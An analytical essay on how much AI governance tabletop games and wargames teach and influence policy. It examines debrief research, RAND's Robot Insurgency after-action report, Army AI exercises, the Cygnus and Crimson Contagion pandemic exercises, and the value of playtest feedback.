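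Technology could supply the objective record, but trainers often don't use it to give feedback. Keiser, in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, examined 113 debriefs from 91 studies. For 92% of them, trainers used technology in the task itself, such as a simulator, but they used it to give feedback in only 52%. Keiser found little guidance on how best to use technology in debriefs. The nature of the task may matter as well as the form of the debrief. Keiser and Arthur (2022) analyzed this separately in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*.

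### Whether the result carries over to AI governance games

This research offers less support than it seems to for an organiser's argument that AI governance games teach their players because they end in debriefs and debriefs improve performance. Both premises are weaker than they look, and so is the inference from them.

Good evidence shows that debriefs improve performance on the kinds of task researchers have studied, such as reviving newborn babies, finding a route on foot or running a production line. People do these tasks repeatedly, and trainers know what good performance looks like. Army trainers have written standards for each task, and *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (U.S. Army, 2025) announces a circular that still tells leaders to focus on those standards.

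Even cyber exercises, which resemble AI games more closely, often have a correct answer. *Toss If Perishable* (2026) describes training in which people investigate a security incident. Afterwards, the trainers show them a timeline of what the attackers did and where the evidence was, so that the trainees can compare it with their own investigation. The group then discusses what it learned and where it got stuck. A Robot Insurgency facilitator can tell players that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, but nobody can show them what the president should have done.

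Most people who play an AI governance game probably also get less practice, because they play it only once. The studies that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined averaged about three debriefs each, so many participants could try something new and talk it over again. Gains from training can also fade, and an official may not face an AI crisis for years. Muñoz et al. (2022) suggest measures that trainers can take alongside a debrief to help people keep their skills over the long term.

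Debriefs may also benefit the team more than its individual members. Among debriefs that aimed to improve the team, the average effect was 1.20 when researchers measured the team's performance (0.55 without the outliers) and 0.41 when they measured individuals, though the individual figure comes from only six samples. Players in a governance game usually review it as a group and then return to separate jobs, so the individual figure is more relevant to them. A cabinet committee that played together and kept working together would be closer to the studies that measured teams. Such games can be arranged, since existing groups booked 38 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, though many of these were classes or student societies.

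Some governance games end in a debrief, and the discussion that closes Robot Insurgency covers part of the full procedure. In cyber exercises, people call an immediate debrief a "hot wash". A practitioner writes in *Tabletop Exercise Facilitation Techniques* (2026) that it should take 20 to 30 minutes and is "frequently skipped". This is one person's impression, with no count behind it, but it is plausible because the debrief comes last and loses time whenever an earlier turn runs late.

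Organisers may also use the debrief for purposes other than teaching. After the Warsaw game, the organisers asked players what had felt realistic, what had broken and what they could improve. These questions do more to improve the next version of the game than to teach the players. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), written by the organisers of a workshop on governing complex AI systems, reports that moderated debriefs helped to clarify the scenario's assumptions and to record ideas that fell outside the session's scope. This is good evidence that a debrief is useful for documentation, but it doesn't show whether participants learned. Players do not always value the debrief either, and war college students ranked it as the least useful phase of their game.

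The meta-analyses compare performance with and without a debrief, so they measure what the debrief adds to an exercise. They do not measure what the exercise itself taught, or whether the same officials would have learned more from two hours with a good briefing paper. They therefore would not show that the games teach, even if every game ended in a full debrief.

### Reflection without a right answer

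A defender of these games can reply that people learn from structured reflection even when there is no right answer. Officials who explain their reasoning to each other may notice an assumption they did not know they were making, or discover that a colleague meant something different by "containment". This is a plausible account of how experienced people learn, and some research supports it.

The closest evidence comes from less mechanical tasks. The events that QIC-WD lists as having been studied include business decision-making exercises and practice conversations in which pharmacy, nursing and paediatric students talked to patients about suicidal thoughts or violence at home. A debrief does not seem to need a detailed checklist, since Keiser and Arthur found that looser discussions worked about as well as highly structured ones in healthcare, though not in the military.

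But these tasks still have rough standards. A business exercise can produce a measurable result, and an experienced nurse can tell whether a student asked a patient directly about suicide. Trainers might disagree about the best conversation, but they would agree about many of the bad ones. With AGI, experts disagree about basic matters such as whether a government should race to build it or slow down.

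The reply is strongest when applied to how players work together. An observer can judge whether a committee shared what its members knew, found out who had the authority to act, or asked what evidence would change its mind, without knowing the right policy on AGI. Debriefs have improved communication and teamwork in other settings, so it is reasonable to expect some improvement here, at least among people who will work together again.

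The case for debriefing is much weaker for strategy. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can reinforce a mistaken account of events, blur responsibility for problems and encourage groupthink. The Army review guards against this with an objective record and an agreed standard, but a group discussing whether to strike back at China has at most the record. If its members leave more united and more certain, they may have learned something or may only have persuaded each other. The notes they wrote before the discussion would at least show how much each member's view had changed.

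A facilitator could fairly tell a Robot Insurgency group that it spent most of the first turn arguing about who had launched the attack and never asked which measures made sense regardless of who was responsible, but could not fairly say that the group should have phoned Beijing.

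## After-action reports and what is done with them

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency, and in October 2025 Smith and colleagues published an after-action report that anyone can download. What readers learn from it depends on how the analysts drew findings from two hours of discussion, and those findings have little effect unless someone with authority acts on them.

### From the room to the page

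RAND's team wanted to know which issues players struggled to make sense of, which capabilities players wished the government had, and which playbooks (prepared plans for a type of emergency) someone should write. Notetakers recorded answers to these questions even when the discussion only implied them. From the notes, analysts picked out the judgments that seemed to have mattered most to the players' decisions, and arrived at seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

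Fixed categories make notes from different groups easier to compare, but they also limit what analysts are likely to find. Many players remarked that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it does in the scenario. One could conclude that governments should do more to stop such agents from getting loose. A notetaker listening for crisis capabilities and playbooks has no obvious place to record that view, and none of the 19 items concerns rules for the companies that build AI agents.

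The four groups were also very different from one another, as the figures that Smith and colleagues give for each run make clear.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (top officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
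| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Everyone in run 4 had worked in government, compared with one person in run 3, which was mostly junior analysts. Agreement between such different groups is more impressive, and all four groups wanted to shut down infected machines. Differences between the groups are harder to interpret because Smith and colleagues report in how many runs a point came up, but not which ones. For example, players in two runs discussed how the public might react to the crisis. If those were runs 1 and 3, this was mostly a concern of analysts, but if one was run 4, experienced officials thought it worth their limited time.

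RAND also made small changes between runs to the scenario and to the courses of action that players discussed, and did not publish a list of them. If the runs are numbered in chronological order, the officials in run 4 played the most heavily revised version, so a difference between run 4 and run 1 could come from the people or from the revisions.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers a longer series of seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026. Players faced a Chinese information campaign that exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, followed by physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They included former federal officials, academics, RAND researchers and law students. The notetakers used a standard template, which should make their notes more consistent. But a group that met in April 2026 knew of AI systems that did not exist when the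 first group met.

The European exercises had the players closest to real decision-makers, because all 45 to 60 participants were senior officials. But Shamir and colleagues held only one session in each country. If the French officials had been more willing than the Germans to confront the company behind the misused AI model, nobody could have told whether the difference was national or depended on who attended that day. Shamir and colleagues sensibly concentrate on issues that dominated all three sessions, though they say there are six and list seven.

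### Four kinds of sentence

After-action reports contain four kinds of sentence that are not equally trustworthy. The first three examples come from Smith and colleagues, and the last comes from RAND's Societal Warfare report.

| What the sentence describes | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| What players did | All four groups tried to shut down infected machines | How people like these respond to this scenario |
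| What players said | The US government is poorly equipped to shut them down | The speakers' opinions, which are worth as much as their knowledge |
| What analysts inferred | The government needs to know which such machines are in use | The analysts' reasoning about what players said |
| What authors recommend | Treat public trust as a national security priority | The authors' judgment, which needs support from outside the game |

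In a discussion-based game, players can act only by giving advice, so their actions are hard to separate from their comments. A group that advises the president to shut down machines has made a choice and accepted its consequences within the story, while a player who remarks that the government could not carry out the shutdown is making a claim about the real world. That remark is expert testimony if it comes from a former deputy secretary, but it may be a guess if it comes from a junior analyst. RAND does not reveal who said what, which probably helps officials speak freely but leaves readers unable to weigh the remarks.

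A report's summary can present the analysts' inference as the players' own view. In the body of their report, Smith and colleagues write that players thought it important to understand the rogue AI, and that this "implied the need" for a way to study AI models quickly. The key takeaways list this capability among three that "emerged as priorities for participants". The players may well have agreed with the analysts' conclusion. But someone who reads only the takeaways will think the players set this priority, when it came at least partly from the analysts' reading of their remarks.

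The word "found" can also mislead. According to the Societal Warfare summary, players found that hostile narratives succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the narratives are convincing. But the players were acting as members of a cabinet-level committee, and the public existed only in the script, so they could argue that distrust was the cause or accept it as part of the story, but they could not find out whether it was. RAND's writers had already built the scenario around a campaign that exploited grievances. The claim may be true, and a study of real influence campaigns could test it.

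Some findings may reflect the method of analysis more than what the players did. Smith and colleagues write that players' assessments and recommendations "consistently hinged on the judgments" they made about key issues. Shenk and colleagues use the same phrase about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Both statements may be accurate, but RAND's analysts read their notes looking for issues on which decisions hinged, so they were likely to find some.

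### Could different play have led to a different finding?

A useful check on any finding is to ask whether the analysts could have reported something else if the players had behaved differently. If not, the finding was built into the game's design.

Smith and colleagues put attribution, the task of working out who was behind the attack, first among their takeaways. Players in all four runs suggested that the government invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. But the designers had withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1 and had listed uncertainty about the attacker among the decisions players would face. Any group told of 26 deaths and several possible culprits will ask who was responsible, so the players' interest in attribution may reflect the scenario's design.

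Some invented numbers show how little a reader can learn from such a finding. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that rapid attribution is the most valuable capability to build. If it is, perhaps 99% of groups playing this scenario would ask for it. If it is not, perhaps 95% would still ask for it, because the story opens with an unsolved attack. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader's estimate after watching one group ask for attribution rises only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. Repeating the scenario does not help much, since every group meets the same unsolved attack.

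Players judged that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for forceful steps to stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The designers did not force this conclusion. Players could have decided that the first week's work was much the same whoever was to blame, and they did identify some "no-regret" measures that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of military systems and isolating data centres that might be infected.

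Future runs could give RAND a good test of how much attribution matters, since Smith and colleagues say players in them may be able to trace the attack quickly. If those players give the president clearly different advice in turn 1 than the original players did, that would support the case for attribution. If they spend the turn on the same emergency measures, the original players probably overrated it.

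Other findings from the same scenario pass the check more easily. In two runs, players disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. The script did not require that argument. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. The global threat in turn 2 pushed them towards this, but they could have chosen secrecy or tried to gain an advantage over China. A finding that could have gone the other way is stronger evidence. If, again using invented figures, 80% of groups would ask for a back channel when American policy circles generally favour one, and 30% when they don't, a single group's request would raise a reader's confidence that those circles favour one from 50% to 73%.

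The European findings are mixed in the same way. The designers had the state fund the company whose model criminals were misusing, so officials were bound to discuss the embarrassment of turning on a national champion. In turn 2, the designers introduced a rival model with open weights, which anyone could download and run, so officials had to discuss how to control such models. Their debate over whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem was less predictable. It suggests how a cabinet might lose the first hours of its response, and gives some support to the officials' wish for agreed thresholds.

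### What the reports leave out

The Two Moonshots exercises, in which China and an American company both pursue AGI, show why a reader needs to know what players believed beforehand. Predd and colleagues observed that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's AI progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were open to giving up some advantage for an understanding with China. The players probably arrived with many of these views. If so, the balance of recommendations depended as much on who was invited as on the scenario.

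To find players for Robot Insurgency, RAND began with officials whose offices worked on AI policy and added agencies with national security responsibilities. It then invited people recommended by other invitees or by RAND's own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it favours people who already think AI is important, so their concern at the end of a run is weak evidence that the run caused it. A one-page questionnaire beforehand would help to separate the concern players arrived with from any the run caused.

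Smith and colleagues also don't report how many players dissented. They write that "many" or "some" players held a view, which could mean two people or ten. This is defensible because they were collecting ideas, and an idea can be good even if only one person has it. In one run, for example, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone network, so the government would need another way to communicate. The 50 players were also not a random sample, so a percentage could suggest more precision than the exercise had.

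The defence works for ideas but not for claims about what players preferred. When analysts report that a group favoured something, readers need to know whether nearly everyone agreed or one confident person persuaded the rest. Organisers could find out by collecting a private written recommendation from each player before the group settles on its advice, just as players write private notes before a debrief. Analysts could then report, for example, that nine of 11 officials backed a shutdown and explain why two did not.

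Smith and colleagues also report no measure of what the players learned, which is understandable for a game meant to inform analysts. Their "next steps" are to run the scenario again with better-developed options, ask players to criticise draft playbooks, and compare results across scenarios. They do not plan to ask the agencies whose officials took part whether anyone has started to write a playbook.

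### The improvement plan

Emergency managers have a standard process for acting on exercise reports. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the US government's guidance on planning, running and evaluating exercises for disasters and attacks. Organisers choose objectives, and evaluators rate how well participants carried out the tasks each objective requires, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". The evaluators then draft an after-action report, and the participating organisations meet to correct it and agree on what to fix.

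The agreed fixes go into an improvement plan, a table that accompanies the report. Each row gives a problem, a corrective action, the organisation responsible, a contact person, and start and finish dates. Someone then tracks the actions until they are complete, and a later exercise tests whether they worked.

An invented row for Robot Insurgency shows the difference this makes. The problem might be that officials did not know whom to call to switch off a fleet of delivery robots. The corrective action would be to list the ten largest manufacturers, with a contact at each who answers at any hour. One office in the Department of Homeland Security would be responsible, and a named official would have 90 days to finish. Six months later, staff could test the list by calling all ten numbers at three in the morning and counting how many are answered.

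A think tank cannot write such a plan alone, because it has no authority over the agencies that would do the work. Smith and colleagues address their report to interested policymakers, researchers and the public, and no particular office has to reply. Societal Warfare recommends naming clear leads for hostile campaigns that cross state lines, but only the government can name them. An official who played could adopt one item back at the office. That would be a change in behaviour, the third of Kirkpatrick's four levels, but nobody else would hear about it without follow-up.

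Completing an action also does not prove that it has made a difference. An agency may tick off "write a playbook" even though its duty officers have never opened the document. For this reason, the last step in the guidance is another exercise.

### What followed the US Army's exercises

The US Army acted on both of its recent AI exercises and left a public record of doing so. The exercises were closer to structured meetings with suppliers than to the games that RAND runs. On 16 September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll brought executives from leading technology and industrial companies to the Pentagon. The Army presented operational problems, such as how to use AI on a battlefield with poor communications, and asked the companies how they would solve them.

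In March 2026, the U.S. Army announced Project ARIA, a programme to put AI to use quickly. The Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) traces the project to the September exercise. One team is automating the Army's budget process, another is building a library of AI models for soldiers to use in the field, and a third is using AI to manage supplies, starting at a depot in Alabama. According to Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026), about 20 companies took part in the exercise and roughly 11 were closely involved in the work that followed.

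David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, told Federal News Network that a budget tool had gathered information on an African site in a few minutes, a task that had taken three staff about two weeks, and that the results were very similar. He also expected savings of close to $100 million in fiscal 2026 and about $70 million in 2027. Those savings come from retiring and merging old business systems, which the Army had to do before AI could access the data. The exercise deserves some credit if it gave the Army a reason to start, but the old systems were already costing money before the exercise, and the estimate comes from an official promoting the project.

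The second exercise, on 27 April 2026, dealt with cyber defence in a 2027 scenario where an enemy uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can respond. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event with 14 senior executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Army hoped to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a free-form seminar in which each executive offered suggestions and officers then asked questions.

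By August the Army had made some progress towards an improvement plan. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told Breaking Defense (*Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*, 2026) that the event had identified 17 to 20 efforts worth attention and that the Army was pursuing three. They were AI that responds to attacks by itself, AI agents that deceive attackers, and AI that audits the security of the Army and its suppliers. Pugh wanted monthly updates on each, with everyone who could remove obstacles present in the same room. Without that, Pugh said, a new priority might push the work aside.

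Project Griffin, the effort on automatic responses, is the easiest to follow. The Army asked companies for proposals in a notice, reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, that described the project as part of its AI tabletop exercise programme. It received more than 100 proposals, Pugh told an audience in October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The Army narrowed the field to ten companies and then chose two, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reported. The selection came nearly six months after the exercise, about twice the Army's hoped-for maximum but still quick for a military purchase.

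The exercise led to the project in the sense that the paperwork connects them, but several facts suggest that the Army might have done much the same without it. In August 2025, before either exercise, the head of Army Cyber Command described about a dozen AI projects, some of which used AI agents. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) adds that the Army already wanted AI to carry out autonomous defensive operations in the long term, a goal close to that of Project Griffin. Officials had also set aside money for rapid purchases before the April exercise. In the same month, the command began building a workforce of AI agents under a separate task force, and MeriTalk's account of that work does not mention the exercise.

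The imagined-alternative check gives a similar result. Pugh said the Army had come to identify existing AI tools that could help its defenders, and the people it asked worked for companies that sell such tools, so the session was very unlikely to end with advice to buy less AI. Amazon Web Services attended and won part of the contract. The large number of competitors makes favouritism less likely, but the company still had an interest in what the Army concluded.

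The exercise probably helped the Army choose among its options and move faster. It may also have taught Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who now heads Army Cyber Command, the less predictable lesson that the Army needs a policy on when an AI agent may act without a person's approval. Eubank wrote down 19 points, none of them a product, and told reporters that this was one of the biggest. The three efforts the Army chose to pursue first are all about technology, but Eubank's staff also began work on the policy. In October, Eubank said the command was still keeping people in the loop while it decided which tasks agents could do alone. The public record doesn't show how much of that thinking came from the exercise.

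### A playbook that was already on its way

In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours working out how they would share information after an attack on an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise later that year and, in January 2025, published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents and what CISA may do with that information.

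The June exercise cannot have prompted the decision to write the playbook, because CISA had already scheduled the playbook for the end of the year when it announced the exercise. The exercise may have improved the contents, and CISA says the insights of about 150 specialists in the two exercises shaped them. Comparing drafts from before and after the exercises would show which passages changed. Organisers who hope to show that a game influenced a plan would need a dated copy of the plan from before the run.

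The playbook's value also depends on CISA, the agency behind it. By February 2026, CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff, and people who had worked with it told CyberScoop, for *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, that its coordination with industry was much weaker. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that a congressional hearing heard in November that the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House says CISA has begun to hire again. A company following the playbook today may reach an office with fewer people, some of whom will never have taken part in the exercises. An improvement plan would have marked the playbook as complete in 2025 and would still list it that way.

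### Two pandemic exercises

Governments have also run exercises, recorded accurate lessons and then left most of them unused. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government departments, health services and local emergency bodies spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, wrote a report with 22 detailed lessons. The agency concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and raised concerns about whether social care could cope.

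The government set up a board to act on the findings, but preparing to leave the European Union without a deal drew staff away from the work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that the government had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons by the time Covid-19 arrived. Officials did draft a pandemic influenza bill after Cygnus, and the government used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so the public could not press it to act on the rest.

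The American exercise Crimson Contagion came much closer to the real event. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services had federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals respond to a fictional influenza virus that began in China and was expected to kill 586,000 Americans. A draft report from that October, which The New York Times obtained the following March, described confusion about which agency was in charge and the country's inability to make enough protective equipment and medicine. Covid-19 reached the United States about three months after the draft, which was too little time to build new factories but enough for officials to settle who was in charge.

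Both exercises taught true and relevant lessons, and the players had probably learned them. But no one responsible for acting on the lessons had both the money and a reason to finish that work ahead of more urgent tasks. The Army's lessons had such a person from the start, partly because they matched what its leaders already wanted and what its suppliers hoped to sell. Whether an institution acts on a lesson is therefore better evidence of its priorities than of the lesson's quality.

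The proposals from AI governance games vary in the same way. Several of RAND's groups wanted AI tools for cyber defence, which the Army is already buying. All four groups in Robot Insurgency also discussed the need for backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Those would be expensive, bring little benefit in an ordinary year and need many organisations to cooperate, much like the improvements to social care that Britain did not make after Cygnus.

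## Playtest feedback: judging the game from players' comments

An after-action report covers what players decided and said about the subject of a game. Designers also need to know how well the game worked, so they hold playtests. A playtest tests the game, not its players, so it can succeed even if the players learn nothing about AI. Players can also learn a lot from a game that still needs major changes.

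*Successful Playtesting* (Bennett, 2019) describes the British Ministry of Defence's four-stage procedure. The team that built the game first plays it alone to try out the scenario, the adjudication and the plan for recording data. It then checks whether the parts work together quickly and simply enough. The third stage is a full test exercise with a representative of the sponsor present, and the last is a rehearsal shortly before the real event, when no new problems should appear. *The Phases of a Wargame*, a guide from the US Naval Postgraduate School, puts playtesting after the phase in which designers decide what data to collect, so a playtest can also show whether the notetakers can keep up.

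### What a playtest can and cannot show

Players are good witnesses to some features of a game because they experience them directly:

- Whether the rules are clear. In the playtest of The Endgame, a team could declare almost any action, such as a Chinese cyberattack on the United States. Players had no way to tell how much one team could do in a turn or what the facilitator would allow, according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*.
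- Whether every role has something to do. Three Endgame players formed a team called The Public. They spent two rounds grumbling and then attempted something like a coup, which nobody resolved before the game ended.
- Whether the pace is workable. HvA's *Age of Intelligence* describes a game about AI and ethics that the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran for 30 students and staff in December 2024. It packed nine rounds into three hours, and in interviews players brought up the word "chaos".
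- Whether play stays on the subject. A game about AI treaties has a problem if the teams spend most of their time trading shares.

Designers can fix faults like these and then test the repair. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre did this in a pilot that used AI to help run a wargame, described in its *From Strategy to Code*. When the AI played a whole game by itself, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In a playtest with people, it explained the rules well but still applied them inaccurately. The team rewrote the rules in a more structured format and tested again, and the AI followed them much better. The team could recognise the improvement because it could check the AI's play against the rules.

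Playtest comments cannot show that a game's lesson is true. Players can agree that the rules were clear and the story gripping even when the story rests on a mistake about how governments work. Comments written on the day also cannot show whether players will remember the lesson a year later.

The comments also depend on who the playtesters are. Bennett says it is often difficult to get senior people to playtests, and suggests using retired officials or others who can accurately represent the eventual players. The Endgame's designer tested it on volunteers in Berkeley days before presenting it to AI executives. If the volunteers found the rules confusing, the executives probably would too, but the executives might have had far more to say about whether the game's companies behaved like real ones.

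### Three runs of an animal welfare game

Sentient Futures developed its game about AGI and animals over three runs. The team first played the AI Futures Project's exercise unaltered, then wrote a new scenario about animals and ran it at the Compassionate Futures Summit. It revised the game again to make it smoother and more useful before running it in Warsaw with 19 leaders of the movement.

The players, mostly in pairs, represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, advocates, funders and the media. The story began in January 2029, with JD Vance's administration governing the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second of four rounds, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

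The advocates tried familiar tactics. Their large campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa had little effect on consumers because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. An undercover investigation in China failed. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until AGI made them replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them. Newly rich employees of AI companies gave hundreds of millions of dollars to the movement, but then the US government withdrew or froze the tax-exempt status of some groups, and one donor tried to assassinate the president. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement collapsed, and by the last turn the world seemed close to war.

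Sentient Futures sent the players a feedback form afterwards and published seven comments, which it had selected and paraphrased. One player said only that the game had made them sad. Another thought the movement should focus on what will work in the next five years rather than what worked in the past ten. A third saw room for more cooperation with farming technology companies to reduce suffering, but found it deeply unsatisfying to rely on that alone.

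The organisers said that if they ran the game again, they would make players take more actions about animals and fewer about the AI race. They had also simplified many parts of the game to keep it moving, and warned that its outcomes were a starting point for thinking about strategy, not a prediction.

### Comments about the game and comments about the world

Several of the Warsaw comments could be complaints about the game or conclusions about the future of the animal movement.

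| What a player said, in paraphrase | If it is about the game | If it is about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs of the animal game ended in US–China escalation, with animals sidelined | The scenario steers play towards conflict | Rivalry between great powers will crowd out animal welfare |
| The animal groups were badly underprepared | Players needed more time to plan | The movement has no strategy for advanced AI |
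| Ordinary campaigns lost their force and had no time to work | Four rounds are too few for slow tactics | AI will change society faster than campaigns can |
| Rogue actors had large but unpredictable effects | Dramatic actions got dramatic results | Lone extremists could derail the movement |

If a designer thinks a player's comment is about the game, they will change the rules. If an advocate thinks it is about the world, they may change a charity's strategy, which would be a mistake if the comment was about a fault in the game. The organisers can often find out which it is by asking one more question. Sentient Futures had emailed players a preparation packet and recommended an article on strategies for animal advocates in the face of advanced AI, so it could ask players who said they had no plan whether they had read both. Those who had were probably describing the movement, while those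 who had not opened the email were describing their own preparation.

The comment on campaigns is harder to settle, although the organisers drew the same conclusion and listed it as an implication for the movement. Checking it would mean comparing the game's timetable with how long past campaigns took to succeed, which doesn't require playing the game.

Organisers can also be tempted to treat "chaos" as a good sign. HvA's team believes it shows that the game captures the subject's complexity, and that this is part of what makes playing meaningful. That may be right, since real negotiations over AI are confusing, but a badly organised game is also chaotic, and a team that counts confusion as a success will find it hard to notice faulty rules. The team could ask players what confused them, to separate realistic difficulties, such as not knowing what China wanted, from flaws in the game, such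 as not knowing whose turn it was.

### Questionnaires and what they pick up

Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and read 14 closely, all on exercises about IT or cybersecurity. Six of the 14 dealt with evaluating the exercise itself, but none of the six reported a specific research method. Organisers usually relied on informal discussion, asking trainees for their reflections or talking with the facilitators. One group counted the messages that trainees sent. Another had experts survey the trainees and evaluate what they had produced, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend only on the trainees' opinions.

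Vykopal and colleagues say that preparing exercises by hand leaves instructors little time for evaluation. The same is probably true of AI governance games, where a few people often write the scenario, run it and report on it. They also found no paper in their review that supplied materials other teachers could use directly. Sentient Futures did publish its scenario, slides, role cards and feedback form, so another group could run the same game and compare players' comments.

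A written questionnaire is not necessarily better evidence than players' comments. In *AgentBnB*, four volunteers imagined having a job interview on Friday and rated how likely they were to prepare with the computer version of the game, in which AI agents play the rest of the team, and with the physical cards. The computer version averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the cards 2.25. But the card game needs a group and a human facilitator, so the scenario strongly favored the computer version, and the volunteers did not have the cards during the study. One of the four also failed a check on whether they were reading the questions. All four scored full marks on a three-question quiz, but they took it only after playing, so they may already have known the answers. *AgentBnB* describes the study as a first pilot, with harder questions planned, which is a sensible use of a playtest.

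*AEGIS* has a much stronger design. The Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre wanted to know whether attack scenarios written with AI could replace those that experts had spent months preparing for a large exercise in 2025. The day after the exercise, each participant rated three scenarios, two by people and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They scored each scenario on 12 statements, using a seven-point scale. Two statements were about perceived learning (for example, "This scenario improved my understanding of how to respond to this type of threat"), three about engagement, three about believability and four about challenge. Of 129 participants, 75 gave usable answers.

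The AI and human scenarios received almost identical ratings, averaging 5.48 and 5.51 for perceived learning and 5.66 and 5.69 for believability. The researchers had decided to treat ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, here about half a point, and the uncertainty around each difference stayed well inside that limit.

The scenarios themselves were quite different, with attackers breaking into 11 and 28 machines in the human ones and three and four in the AI ones. The researchers suggest that simpler attacks may be good enough for training. Another possibility is that the questionnaire doesn't pick up such differences, and two results point that way. First, the four scales were highly correlated (0.83 to 0.90), and the researchers attribute most of this to a single general impression of a scenario's quality. Second, between 76% and 83% of the variation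 in ratings came from differences between people, so a participant who rated one scenario highly tended to rate the others highly too.

None of this proves that the scenarios differed in training value. The researchers could test whether the questionnaire detects a worse scenario by including one with deliberate faults and seeing whether its ratings fall. Until someone does that, organisers of AI governance games can borrow the statements but should be cautious about treating the learning score as separate from the enjoyment score. The researchers defend perceived learning by arguing that a debrief with concrete feedback makes people better judges of their own progress. That defence doesn't apply to an AGI game, which has no right answer to show players afterwards.

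### Perceived realism

Perceived realism is how true to life players think a game is. Evaluators measure it because players who do not believe in a scenario may stop taking their decisions seriously. In the Singapore study, believability was closely associated with engagement, though the researchers point out that they cannot tell from their data which caused which.

The value of a realism rating depends on what the rater knows. A cyber defender can compare an imaginary attack with real ones. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a game about the defence of the Arctic in which AI played Russia. The organisers asked both the NATO defence attachés who had played and Russia experts who had not whether the AI's conduct was plausible. Including the outside experts is useful because people who have spent hours responding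 to an opponent may be reluctant to conclude that it made no sense. NSI acknowledges that these judgments are a substitute for having real Russians, or allied officials acting as them, in the game.

An organiser of an AI governance game could copy this by sending a summary of the run to outsiders. A former European trade official could say whether the EU would refuse Golden Wing chicken, and a meat company executive could say whether American producers would respond by developing their own version. But nobody has the experience to judge whether a superhuman AI behaved realistically, so a high rating for that part of a game mainly shows that it matched what the rater expected.

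Sentient Futures took some reassurance from real events. The day after the Warsaw game, someone assassinated the American political activist Charlie Kirk, and earlier in the year an executive order had threatened some organisations' tax-exempt status. The organisers wrote that the game's most outrageous events now felt less implausible. Kirk's killing is a fair reason to think players should not have dismissed political violence as absurd, but it is weak evidence about whether a donor to animal charities would try to kill a president. People also remember the events that came true more easily than those that didn't. A fairer check would be to list all the game's main events on the day it was played and later count how many had happened, though most of the counting will have to wait because the game is set in 2029.

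### A short game and a long one

A player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* compared two games, apparently The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise. The first took an hour and a half and the second more than six hours, but the player reported having "maybe learned approximately as much" from each.

If that is right, the short game taught about four times as much per hour, which would matter a lot to anyone trying to book senior officials. But the remark is one person's tentative estimate, and the two games differed in much more than length. The order also matters, because people have less to learn from a second game on the same subject when they have already met many of its ideas. Organisers could reasonably try a 90-minute version on the strength of this remark, but they would then have to test both versions on similar people.

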